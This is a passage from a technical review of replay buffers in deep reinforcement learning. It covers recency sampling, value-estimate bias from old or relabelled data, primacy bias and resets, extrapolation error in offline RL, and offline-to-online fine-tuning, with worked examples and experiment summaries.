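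The test of replay volume used SimbaV2, a recent actor-critic algorithm, on 13 tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of control tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. With batches of 256, the replay ratio ranged from 2 to 1/16, which is 512 to 16 transitions per step. Uniform and recency-biased sampling gave similar scores at the highest ratios, but the advantage of recency bias grew as the ratio fell or the batches got smaller. An agent that replays hundreds of transitions per step will train on recent experience often enough even if it samples uniformly.

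A separate experiment tested the effect of entropy with BRC, an algorithm that trains one agent on many humanoid tasks. Three of the sampling schemes had almost the same expected recency, about 0.85. The smooth sampler scored highest, followed by a uniform buffer of about 300,000 transitions and then a uniform buffer of one million. Emphasizing Recent Experience, an older method, scored lowest. When tuned to this recency, it drew many of its batches from a very small window of new transitions. Korniak and colleagues attribute the smaller uniform buffer's advantage over the larger one to its fresher data. Fedus and colleagues had found that a larger buffer did better for Rainbow at a fixed replay ratio, so neither result gives a general rule about buffer size.

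Replay volume does not explain all the results. FastTD3, which trains on data from 128 simulated robots at once, learned up to 1.35 times as fast with the smooth sampler, and Korniak and colleagues class it as a low-volume method. But it makes one update per 64 environment steps with batches of 32,768, so it replays 512 transitions per environment step. That equals the highest volume in the SimbaV2 test, where recency bias made little difference. The number of updates may therefore matter separately from the number of transitions replayed.

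None of these experiments measured value error, and part of the gain came from changing the actor's batches, not the critic's. Korniak and colleagues applied the smooth sampler separately to the critic and the actor of BRC, and attributed a 6.6% improvement to the critic's batches and 6.3% to the actor's. Fresher data for the actor changes which states the policy trains on, which can raise the score without making the critic more accurate.

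### Whether old multi-step returns do harm

Fedus and colleagues found that agents needed multi-step returns to benefit from a larger buffer, even though these returns should make value estimates too low when the data comes from an older, worse policy. The error should also grow as the data gets older.

Fedus and colleagues added each of Rainbow's four main components to DQN separately and raised the buffer's capacity from one million to ten million transitions on 20 games. Only the version with multi-step returns improved substantially. Removing multi-step returns from Rainbow eliminated its gain from the larger buffer, while removing any of the other components did not. They did not correct the multi-step returns for actions chosen by older policies.

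The experimenters tested two explanations for why a larger buffer helps DQN when it uses multi-step returns. The first is that these returns give the bootstrapped estimate less weight. A three-step return, for example, multiplies it by γ³ instead of γ. But DQN with one-step targets and the same smaller multiplier still did not benefit from a larger buffer. The second is that multi-step returns are noisier, and a large buffer steadies training by keeping a more stable mix of experience. To reduce this noise, the experimenters turned off a setting that makes the games randomly repeat the agent's previous action. The gains from a larger buffer shrank, as predicted, but did not disappear, so noise can explain only part of the effect.

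A three-step return includes only two actions by the older policy after the action being valued. Kleuker and colleagues trained SAC's critic on much longer stored segments, of 32 to 256 steps, without correction. Their targets were λ-returns, which average returns of different lengths and give the longer ones less weight. A reward k steps ahead is weighted by (γλ)ᵏ, so with λ = 0.9, for example, the factor λᵏ reduces the weight of a reward 32 steps ahead by 97%. Choices that the older policy made late in a segment then have little influence on the target.

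They did about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, with randomly chosen settings for each algorithm. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, the agent with replayed λ-returns worked well with the largest share of settings, and it reached the highest peak score on five of them. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, it did not improve on ordinary SAC.

The results show that an agent that uses uncorrected returns from old data can perform well. The experiment cannot show how large the bias was, because Kleuker and colleagues compared returns, not value errors, and the agents that replayed segments also used larger batches and a different update schedule. The policy may have changed too little while a segment was in the buffer to cause much error, or the estimates may have been well below the true values but still ranked the actions correctly.

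Panahi and colleagues provide some evidence that the bias can reduce scores. Their method, Endpoint Replay, compresses a large buffer into a much smaller one. Recent transitions go into a small ordinary buffer. As they leave it, the method joins them into ten-step transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. A ten-step transition records the starting state and action, the discounted sum of the next ten rewards, and the final state and action.

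To counter returns that are too low, the critic uses expectile regression, which gives high outcomes more weight. In the earlier example of the door, where 70% of the stored two-step returns were 0 and the rest were 9, the ordinary average was 2.7 although the true value was 9. If outcomes above the estimate receive nine times the weight of those below, the estimate u settles where

0.9 × 0.3 × (9 − u) = 0.1 × 0.7 × u

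which gives about 7.1. This is much closer to the current policy's value.

On 12 Atari games with ten seeds each, the full method beat a version with ordinary squared loss in 79 of 120 paired runs when the buffer held 100,000 transitions, and in 93 of 120 when it held 20,000. These results are consistent with pessimistic returns having lowered the agents' scores. But the comparison measured only scores, and higher value estimates can also raise scores in other ways, such as by encouraging exploration.

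The remedy can itself bias estimates upward. If the returns of 0 and 9 came from chance rather than a worse policy, the true value would be 2.7 and the expectile estimate of 7.1 would be far too high. Panahi and colleagues prove that their procedure reaches the best policy when the environment is deterministic, and they warn against using it where outcomes are highly random.

### Estimates that training never corrects

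Shrinking a buffer by keeping only every tenth transition can cause another error, which Panahi and colleagues measured directly. The agent bootstraps from next states that no longer begin any stored transition, and nothing corrects the values of those states unless the buffer contains similar ones. Endpoint Replay avoids this error by joining its transitions into a chain, where the end of one transition is the start of another, so the agent trains on every state it bootstraps from.

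The test used Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. A Double DQN agent trained for 50,000 steps with a buffer of 10,000 transitions, by which point it played well. It then continued to play and learn for another 50,000 steps with a store of 1,000 transitions in place of that buffer. The store contained either chained ten-step transitions, every tenth transition, or a random sample of past transitions. Each version ran 100 times.

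During this second phase, the experimenters measured the squared error between the values the agents bootstrapped from and the returns that had followed those states. The error rose at first in all three groups. It then fell for agents with chained transitions, whose scores recovered quickly, but kept rising in the other two groups, whose scores declined. The returns came from earlier versions of a changing policy, so they are only a rough reference. Because the error was squared, it also does not show whether the values were too high or too low.

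With chained transitions, agents could match a full buffer while storing far less. A store of 100,000 transitions did better than a buffer of one million in six of the 12 Atari games, equally well in one and slightly worse in five. A store of 20,000 did at least as well in five of the 12.

### Heavy reuse and early experience

An agent can learn more from limited experience by making more updates per step. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, trained DQN with between 1 and 32 updates per step on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over 30 runs per setting, the average score took about 200,000 steps to stabilise with one update per step and about 50,000 with four or more. Scores also varied less between runs with more updates.

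On harder tasks, heavy reuse can stop an agent from learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the agent overfitting its first experiences so much that it can no longer learn properly from later ones. In their account, the agent then acts badly and collects poor data, which makes recovery harder.

A buffer that never discards anything makes early experience even more influential. If an agent samples one transition uniformly from the buffer at each of a million steps, it samples the transition from step 10,000 about 4.6 times on average, but the one from step 900,000 about 0.1 times. A higher replay ratio raises both figures proportionally.

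Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case of reuse on a simulated four-legged robot. A SAC agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

In another experiment, a SAC agent made nine updates per step and performed poorly. The experimenters gave its buffer to a new agent with newly initialised networks and the same settings. Across ten runs, the new agent improved rapidly towards the best performance on the task. The failing agent had therefore collected data good enough to learn from, and the problem was in its networks.

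Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, they reset SAC's networks completely every 200,000 steps. Averaged over the middle half of runs, SAC's score rose from 501 to 656, and that of DrQ, an agent that learns from images, rose from 569 to 762. The 95% intervals overlap for SAC but not for DrQ. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer of an agent called SPR raised its score from 0.380 to 0.478. Emptying the buffer at each reset greatly reduced performance.

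These comparisons measured returns, so they show that the networks had lost the ability to learn but not what was wrong with their value estimates. Hussing and colleagues examined those estimates.

### Diverging values

Hussing and colleagues repeated the test on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. Their SAC agents collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them before normal training began. Average Q-values started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. Agents that made more of these initial updates reached higher Q-values and later scored lower on the task.

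The excessive values were for states and actions in the buffer. An agent that had merely overfitted should have predicted these accurately and gone wrong elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues therefore argue that the networks failed to fit even the data they had. They propose the following explanation:

1. The actor proposes an action in the next state that the buffer hardly contains, and the critic overestimates its value.
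2. The training target includes this estimate, so the critic raises its value for the recorded action that led there.
3. The optimiser, Adam, carries part of each update over into later ones, so it keeps pushing the values upwards.
4. The higher values enter the next targets, and the cycle repeats.

One experiment tested the role of unfamiliar actions by adding a penalty that kept the actor close to the actions in the buffer during the initial updates. The values then grew much less, though still too much. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as SAC does, did not prevent divergence. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways of limiting overfitting, only reduced the divergence.

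Values can also diverge in ordinary training, without an initial phase of heavy training. Five SAC agents learned to make a simulated humanoid run, with 32 updates per step, and their values diverged at unpredictable times, not only early on. Early experience alone does not explain this. Hussing and colleagues suggest that divergence depends on how well the data covers the possible states and actions. That would fit the good results on Mountain Car, which has only three actions and a state made up of the car's position and speed.

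The two studies differ on whether the damage is permanent. Most of Hussing and colleagues' agents eventually recovered, once new data had brought their value estimates down. Some did not, after their value estimates dropped suddenly and their networks began to represent different states almost identically. The four-legged robot in the earlier study did not recover either, but it had a harder task and only a tenth as many initial transitions, so the two results do not contradict each other.

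Hussing and colleagues' own remedy changes one line of the critic's code. The last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, called features, and the critic divides them by their overall length before computing the Q-value:

normalised features = features ÷ √(sum of squared features)

Features of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do features of 300 and 400. The earlier layers can no longer inflate the Q-value by producing larger features, so only the final layer's weights set its scale.

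With this change, agents began to learn immediately even after 100,000 initial updates. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, so the average Q-value should be about a tenth of the undiscounted return. The normalised critic's values were close to that. This comparison checks the overall level of the Q-values but not whether they rank actions correctly.

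On a set of Control Suite tasks with ten seeds each, SAC with normalisation clearly outperformed ordinary SAC at both 8 and 32 updates per step. At 8 updates, it did about as well as SAC with resets at 32. Later algorithms use similar safeguards. SimbaV2 also normalises its features, and Korniak and colleagues note that BRO, a heavily regularised algorithm from 2024, makes ten updates per step.

### Agents without a buffer

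An agent that discards each transition after use cannot learn wrong values from old data. But it also loses the varied batches and repeated use of data that a buffer allows, so comparing its score with a replay agent's does not isolate the effect of bias.

Running many copies of the environment in parallel gives an agent varied data without a buffer. Kleuker and colleagues trained versions of SAC this way on fresh multi-step returns. On tasks with discrete actions, these versions had peak scores about a third lower than ordinary SAC, which replays single transitions. On tasks with continuous actions, the version that used λ-returns worked well under a larger share of settings than ordinary SAC did.

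Replaying stored segments improved the results further on both groups of tasks, at least with segments of 32 steps, the only length used both with and without a buffer. Agents without a buffer learn from fresh returns, which avoid the bias from older policies, so the benefits of replay outweighed any harm from that bias.

Panahi et al. also mention streaming methods (Vasan et al., 2024; Elsayed et al., 2024), which learn without a buffer. A direct test of replay bias would train both streaming and replay agents and compare their Q-values with measured returns.

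## Experiments on fixed buffers and the behaviour they produce

An agent that trains on a fixed buffer cannot change its data, so experimenters can study errors in its value estimates separately from changes in its experience. Offline reinforcement learning works this way, for example when a program learns from a robot's logs without taking any actions itself. Such agents often learn much worse policies than the agents that recorded the data. A major cause is extrapolation error, which is error in the estimated values of actions that are rare or absent in the buffer.

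### How one missing action affects the others

Suppose a robot moves through rooms A, B and C, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Moving forward takes it from A to B and from B to C without a reward. Moving forward from C earns 1 and ends the episode. In A, the robot can also leave through a side door, which earns 2 and ends the episode. In C, it can also jump, which earns nothing and ends the episode. The buffer contains every action except the jump.

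Moving forward is worth 1 in C, 0.9 in B and 0.81 in A, so the robot should use the side door. Q-learning can reach the opposite conclusion:

1. To compute the target for moving from B to C, the agent needs the highest value among the actions in C.
2. No stored transition contains the jump, so training never compares its value with a real result. The network still produces a number for it, which depends on the starting weights and on what the network learned about similar states and actions. Suppose that number is 6.
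3. The max selects this 6 over the correct value of 1 for moving forward, so the target in B is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 instead of 0.9.
4. Bootstrapping carries the error back to A, where the target for moving forward becomes 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86 instead of 0.81.
5. In A, the robot now prefers moving forward to the side door. It walks to C, jumps and earns nothing.

The buffer held all the data needed to choose correctly in A, but the agent chose wrongly because of a guessed value for an action two rooms away. More training on the same transitions may not help, because the value estimate for each one already matches its target.

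A guess of −6 would not have affected the target here, because the max would not have selected it. So even if guesses are too low as often as they are too high, they still push targets upwards, as with any maximum over noisy estimates. In algorithms with an actor, the actor takes the place of the max. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, describes much the same feedback loop that Hussing and colleagues proposed to explain diverging values in heavily trained agents.

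Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They attribute the error to missing actions, to buffers with too few samples of chance outcomes, and to training that concentrates on actions the current policy rarely takes. They also prove that an agent that stores values in a table, in a deterministic environment, can evaluate a policy exactly, whatever the rewards, if and only if the buffer contains at least one record of every action the policy takes in each state it reaches. If outcomes depend on chance, matching their true frequencies may take infinitely many records.

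### Three kinds of fixed buffer

Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents on simulated walking robots, using data that another DDPG agent had collected. They used five random seeds and estimated the true values by starting rollouts from 100 state-action pairs in the buffer. The table gives the results for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

| Setting | Data for the new agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All one million transitions from another agent's training, with heavy exploration noise | Much lower returns than the first agent, and very unstable value estimates |
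| Concurrent | The buffer of another agent that was training at the same time | Lower returns in every trial, and diverging value estimates |
| Imitation | One million transitions from a fully trained agent | Failure to learn, and rapidly diverging value estimates |

In the concurrent setting, both agents used the same algorithm and the same buffer, but only the agent that collected the data had stable value estimates. In the imitation setting, the buffer contained only expert behaviour, so the new agent had little basis for estimating the values of most other actions. It soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken.

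To test this explanation, Fujimoto and colleagues restricted which actions the agent could consider. Their algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a separate network to generate actions like those in the buffer. BCQ samples ten of these actions, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. In the corridor, the agent would consider only moving forward in C, so the target in B would be correct.

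BCQ had stable value estimates and matched or beat the agent that collected the data in all three settings. In the imitation setting, when BCQ could make larger adjustments to the generated actions, returns fell and the estimates became less stable. This supports the explanation, because the data stayed the same and only the permitted distance from it changed.

In another test on expert data, the experimenters trained either four or ten value networks and trained the policy to choose actions to which the networks gave similar values. This made the estimates stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and received less reward than BCQ. DDPG did learn successfully from fixed data on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, where 5,000 random steps were enough to cover the possible states and actions.

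### An active and a passive agent

The concurrent setting shows that one agent can fail to learn from data on which another succeeds, but it doesn't show which part of the learning process is responsible. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) investigated this with a stricter comparison called tandem learning. An active Double DQN agent played Atari games and trained as usual. A passive agent with different starting weights trained on the same batches in the same order, but played only during tests. The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled their movement.

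Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of stored states, on average. Their value estimates were usually similar for the actions that the active agent preferred, but less so for the others. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training continued. The experimenters examined three possible causes, mostly on four of the games.

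The passive agent normally bootstrapped, computing its targets from its own value estimates, so its errors could compound. The experimenters instead had it use the active agent's target values or choice of next action, or both. With both, the two networks trained towards identical targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its scores improved only slightly. Bootstrapping had therefore amplified the overestimation but was not the main cause of the poor play.

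Using identical targets did not close the gap because targets apply only to recorded actions. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, for example, an agent takes each non-greedy action in only 1% of its visits to a state. Both networks train on these few examples. But if the active network overvalues one of these actions, the active agent takes it and records a lower return than the network predicted. If the passive network overvalues a different action, the active agent still rarely takes it, and the batches may never contain the data needed to correct the error.

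The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent explored more. Making the game randomly repeat the previous action had little effect, because this adds randomness without making the agent choose new actions. Giving the passive agent a larger buffer delayed the gap in scores but mostly did not prevent it.

In a harsher test, the experimenters stopped training a well-trained agent and copied its network to a passive agent, which then trained on new data from the original policy. But the passive agent's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Its performance fell more slowly when it trained instead on the original agent's last replay buffer, which held data from many versions of the policy.

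The collapse also occurred without a max in the learning target. In another version, the copy learned to predict the actual return that followed each recorded action, without bootstrapping. Its average error on the recorded data became small, but it still played very poorly when it chose the highest-valued action. A network trained this way from new starting weights never played better than random.

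**Function approximation.** More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training did not cause the gap between it and the active agent. Changing the optimiser to Adam improved both agents but left the gap about the same. When the passive network learned to copy all the active network's values, including those for actions the active agent did not take, the gap shrank greatly and disappeared in some games. The two agents also scored about the same when the passive agent used the active agent's first four layers and trained only the last one.

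On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, wider networks had smaller gaps and deeper networks had larger ones. This fits the idea that some networks generalise too freely from common actions to rare ones, but the evidence is indirect.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the passive agent fails mainly because its network extrapolates wrongly from data that lacks certain actions. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data. This conjecture goes well beyond their experiments, which mostly used variants of DQN on Atari games and small control tasks. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the comparison to agents that learn a model of their environment. An active agent of this kind can use its own experience to correct the model.

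### From a wrong value to a wrong action

An agent can have accurate values for every recorded action and still behave badly. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states. In state 1, action X earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action Y earns nothing and leads back to state 1. The buffer contains one transition for each of these actions, and the best policy alternates between them.

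With γ = 0.9, a method that estimates values from similar recorded states learns the correct values of 5.26 for X in state 1 and 4.74 for Y in state 2. But the buffer contains only one example of each action, so the method also assigns 5.26 to X in state 2 and 4.74 to Y in state 1. The agent therefore prefers X in both states, although X earns nothing in state 2. The training targets use only recorded actions and are correct, so the error appears only when the agent acts.

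Greedy action selection makes such errors matter more. An agent that takes the highest-valued action will choose the one whose value is most exaggerated if the error is large enough, whereas an average over all actions would give a single bad estimate little weight. That action may lead to a state the buffer hardly covers, where the other estimates are also unreliable. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the familiar states for the rest of the episode, it will have left them within 100 steps in about 63% of episodes. The average error measured on the buffer would not reveal this, because the buffer does not contain the states the agent has reached.

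New experience can break the cycle. If the robot in the corridor can act and its learning rate is 0.5, its first jump lowers the estimated value of jumping from 6 to 3. Replay then lowers the value of moving forward in A to 2.43, still above the side door's 2. A second jump and further replay lower these estimates to 1.5 and about 1.2, so the robot chooses the side door from then on. The estimate for jumping is still too high, but the error no longer affects the robot's choice in A.

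An agent discovers an overestimate by acting on it, a process Kumar, Gupta and Levine call corrective feedback. It avoids actions it undervalues, so it usually needs exploration to correct those estimates. In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues examined how much of its own experience an agent needs. They let the passive agent play too, and it learned from a mixture of the two agents' data. The gap between the agents narrowed substantially when 10% to 20% of the data was the passive agent's own and disappeared when half was.

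### When live buffers do not correct errors

Collecting new data does not always correct wrong value estimates. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) describes how an agent may often visit a state whose value is wrong but rarely visit the later state that causes the error. The agent then trains repeatedly towards the same kind of faulty target.

One example is a tree of seven states, in which each episode starts at the root, passes through one of two branches and ends at one of four leaves. If the agent chooses evenly at each step, it visits each leaf in only a quarter of episodes. The root's value depends on the values below it, which take longer to learn because the agent sees those states less often. If the values were stored in a table, the correct ones would eventually spread up to the root. But the example uses a function approximator that ties the values of some states together,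 so a wrong update near the root can also make a correct leaf value wrong.

Kumar and colleagues prove that in some tasks, the number of training rounds needed grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ, where H sets the depth of the task. With γ = 0.9, increasing H from 10 to 100 multiplies this minimum by about 13,000. The result holds whether training uses only the latest policy's data or a replay buffer that mixes data from all past policies. The proof assumes that every possible transition is available, so poor exploration cannot explain the delay.

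They also trained neural networks on small tasks where they could calculate the optimal values. They made every possible transition available and changed only how much weight each received. When the weights matched how often the latest policy visited each transition, the value error could fall quickly and then stay well above zero. Replay-buffer weights caused this less often, but the value error sometimes rose sharply while returns fell, even after the agent had performed nearly optimally.

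DisCor estimates how wrong each target is and gives more weight to transitions with more accurate targets. Kumar and colleagues report final success rates 50% higher than SAC's on several robot tasks and a benchmark of ten tasks learned together. Success rates alone do not show how much of the gain came from more accurate value estimates.

### Success with large and varied buffers

Agents trained on fixed data can also perform well. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) saved every transition from the training of DQN agents on 60 Atari games. Each dataset contained about 50 million transitions, from nearly random early play to the final policy. They then trained new agents on this data for five times as many updates as the original agents, without restricting the new agents' actions.

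The table gives median scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the fully trained original agent is 100%. QR-DQN learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. REM trains many value estimates together in random mixtures.

| Offline agent | Median score | Games in which it beat the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with the original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
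| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

The datasets were much larger and more varied than those on which offline agents had failed. The passive agents in tandem learning normally drew on only the most recent million transitions. When Agarwal and colleagues kept a random 10% of the episodes, or about five million transitions, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the original agent on most of the five games tested. With 1%, performance collapsed. Data quality mattered less than might be expected, since on most games agents trained on only the first tenth of the data, collected while the original agent still played poorly, beat the best policy that had generated it.

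The variety of data in a buffer can also matter, separately from the buffer's size. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline agents on Atari data from a single policy. The standard algorithms did worse than both that policy and an ordinary online DQN agent. The algorithms with the highest scores also had stable value estimates.

The choice of algorithm also explains part of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues repeated a version of the final-buffer test on three simulated robots. DDPG again did poorly, but TD3 clearly beat the agent that had collected the data and did about as well as BCQ. TD3's twin critics may have limited the overestimation, but the experiment compared returns, not value errors.

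Two features of the Atari comparison make the offline agents look better. The original agents did not use Adam, an optimizer that raised offline DQN's median score by 28.5 percentage points. The offline scores were also the best that the agents reached when tested in the games during training, and their performance eventually fell with further updates. Without tests in the real environment, it would be unclear when to stop training, so these results do not contradict the instability that Ostrovski and colleagues found.

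### Conservative and in-sample value learning

Conservative methods deliberately lower the values of actions that the data does not support. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known of these, conservative Q-learning or CQL, which penalises the values of unfamiliar actions chosen by the current policy. For values stored in a table, a basic form of the penalty gives

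learned value = target − strength × (policy's probability ÷ data's probability − 1)

An action's value falls below the target when the action is more probable under the policy than in the data, and rises when it is less probable.

Suppose that in some state the data contains left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and that left is truly worth 5 and right 8. If the policy always goes right, a penalty with strength 0.5 lowers the estimated value of right to 8 − 0.5 × (1 ÷ 0.1 − 1) = 3.5 and raises that of left to 5.5. The policy then shifts towards left, which makes the penalty on right smaller. The two estimates become equal, at 5.3, when the policy goes right 64% of the time. This policy would earn 6.92 on average, so the estimate is too low. Because of the penalty, the agent still chooses the worse action 36% of the time, even though the buffer contains accurate information about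 right.

In-sample methods instead avoid asking for the value of any action outside the buffer. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, learns a value for each state from the recorded actions alone and uses it in the target in place of the max. Like Endpoint Replay, it relies on expectile regression. If values above the estimate have nine times the weight of those below it, the state in the example would settle at 6.5, since

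0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 6.5) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (6.5 − 5)

This is closer to the best recorded action's value of 8 than the plain average of 5.3 is, but still too low. If an unrecorded action were worth 12, the method would never use that value. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism, that in-sample learning avoids errors about unfamiliar actions but gives up the benefits of generalising beyond the data. It also describes a compromise called DMG, whose targets mix the values of recorded actions with those of actions close to them. Neither approach removes hindsight bias, because the relabelled transitions are in the buffer.

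Another approach, proposed in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to build targets from unfamiliar actions whose values are less uncertain, to reduce the error that accumulates through bootstrapping. This depends on a good measure of uncertainty, since a network's value estimate for an action missing from its training data can be wrong even when the measured uncertainty is low.

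### Value errors when offline agents start to act

If an offline agent's value estimates are too low, it may abandon good actions when it begins to collect its own data. Suppose it values an action at 3 when the true value is 8. If it tries a second action and correctly learns that its value is 5, it may choose the second action over the first until it updates its estimate of the first. Cal-QL, a variant of CQL, is designed to prevent this by keeping learned values from falling below those of a reference policy.

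Newer studies test whether agents should keep their offline critic. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a new critic and trains it on the old data and a small amount of new experience before the policy starts to improve. The agent then combines the two critics' estimates. In tests of TD3 agents, the original method had a noticeable value bias during online training, and adding the new critic reduced it sooner. The study measured bias against the optimal value function rather than the current policy's return, so an agent with a poor policy would seem to undervalue its actions even if it predicted its own returns correctly.

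In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train no critic during the main offline phase, when the policy learns to imitate the data. A new critic then trains on the same data for about 0.5% of all training steps before the agent starts to act. On five groups of simulated object-handling and puzzle tasks, this method did as well as or better than keeping an offline critic. With one algorithm, the success rate on a puzzle that a robot arm solves by pressing buttons rose from below 0.4 to about 0.7. On three other robot tasks, most results were similar with and without the change.

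Li and colleagues argue that offline critics are too pessimistic because most of the recorded attempts failed. As evidence, they show that on one block-handling task the average Q-value stayed lower with the offline critic than with the new one. But success rates were also lower with the offline critic, and a worse policy should have lower values. They compared estimates with exact values only in a grid of 16 states, where the new critic was more accurate. They built that grid so that the offline data would give misleading values, so the result shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Both critics learned from the offline data, which suggests that long training on a fixed buffer may do more harm than the data itself. This would fit the earlier finding that resetting an agent's networks while keeping its buffer can help.

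Keeping what an agent learned offline is sometimes better than discarding it. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared methods across 63 combinations of task, data and offline algorithm, with ten seeds each. They predicted that online training should stay close to the offline policy if that policy scored higher than the data, and keep replaying the data if the data scored higher. The prediction was right in 45 cases, and the opposite happened in three. It held in 24 of the 32 cases where the policy was better and 19 of the 23 where the data was better, but in only two of the eight where they were about equal. In the failures they examined, the agent's errors on the offline data grew rapidly and its Q-values diverged, so online training could bring back the instability seen on fixed buffers even with new experience.

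## Experiments on hindsight relabelling in tasks with chance events

Hindsight relabelling became popular because it let agents learn robot tasks on which they had otherwise made no progress. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that DDPG learned three simulated robot-arm tasks with relabelling and none without it. Lei and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025, with five random seeds per method. The table gives average success rates for three robot-arm tasks and one robotic-hand task, HandReach.

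| Task | DDPG | DDPG with relabelling | SAC | SAC with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchReach | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| FetchPickAndPlace | 3.8% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| FetchPush | 7.0% | 10.2% | 3.2% | 9.4% |
| HandReach | 0% | 23.4% | 0% | 17.6% |

Relabelling helped most on HandReach, where agents without it never succeeded. The gains on FetchPush, 3.2 percentage points for DDPG and 6.2 for SAC, are similar to the variation between runs. All the success rates on FetchPush are also low for a task that Blier and Ollivier describe as easy to solve with hindsight replay. This may be because Lei and colleagues, who were studying how to learn from little experience, trained their agents only briefly.

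These tasks have deterministic physics, so relabelling does not bias their training targets. Plappert and colleagues, who published the Fetch and hand tasks in 2018, also listed open research problems. According to Blier and Ollivier, one was to find an unbiased version of hindsight replay, because the bias can lead to policies with low returns. Showing this effect requires tasks in which the same action can have different results.

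### A risky shortcut and a red light

*USHER* reports the widest range of such tests. Schramm and colleagues compared hindsight replay with their own algorithm, which gives the network both the commanded and rewarded goals and corrects the outcome frequencies with importance weights. They used k = 8 throughout. For most tasks, they trained each method with five random seeds.

They also measured value bias at the starting state. They plot it as curves and describe its direction but do not give its size in numbers.

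In the simplest task, a robot crosses a small grid. A short path to the goal leads through a cell with a 75% chance of stopping the robot, and a longer path avoids it. The robot trained for 1,000 episodes of 30 steps, with its values stored in a table, so the errors cannot come from a neural network. With ordinary Q-learning or USHER, the robot soon learned the correct values and took the long path. With hindsight replay, it overvalued the short path, including the cell just before the dangerous one. It therefore took the short path, succeeded less often and earned less reward than with Q-learning.

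This fits the earlier example of the risky jump, where k = 8 made a 25% chance of success look like 75%. The discount factor in the grid was γ = 0.825. If reaching the goal earns 1, an agent with the correct estimate should accept up to seven extra steps to avoid the risk, because 0.825⁷ ≈ 0.26 is more than 0.25. An agent with an estimate of 75% would accept only one extra step, because 0.825² ≈ 0.68 is less than 0.75.

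In another task, a simulated car has to pass a traffic light that is green for one second, yellow for one and red for four, starting from a random colour. The car trained with hindsight replay ran the red light, while the car trained with USHER waited, succeeded more often and earned more reward. Relabelling favours running the light because only a car that gets through provides relabelled goals on the far side.

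In a third task, the car had to drive around walls while varying amounts of random noise disturbed its actions. Hindsight replay performed well when there was little noise, but it tended to overestimate values more as the noise increased. USHER's performance suffered much less. The growing overestimation is stronger evidence of bias than a fall in success would be, because more noise makes driving harder for any agent. The theory also predicts that overestimation will grow as outcomes become less certain.

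### The freezing jump

Blier and Ollivier tested the freeze action on a torus, a space in which each coordinate wraps around from its maximum to its minimum. Hindsight replay failed, while ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning and δ-DQN succeeded.

Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. Before the five final runs, Blier and Ollivier tried 49 combinations of learning rate and reward scale for hindsight replay, though with only one run each.

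They conclude that the agent learned to freeze every time, but they scored it by its distance from the goal at the end of a 200-step episode. An agent that freezes at a random point ends, on average, a quarter of a lap from the goal in each coordinate, and one that wanders at random ends about as far away. The score therefore cannot distinguish an agent that always freezes from one that has learned nothing.

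Schramm and colleagues repeated the test and reported that hindsight replay did learn to take the freeze action every time, while USHER learned a successful policy. Two other unbiased methods did worse than in the original experiment. DDPG without relabelling rarely found its goals, and δ-DDPG, a version of δ-DQN for continuous actions, suffered from noisy updates. Episodes in the repeated test lasted only 50 steps, which may have made exploration harder.

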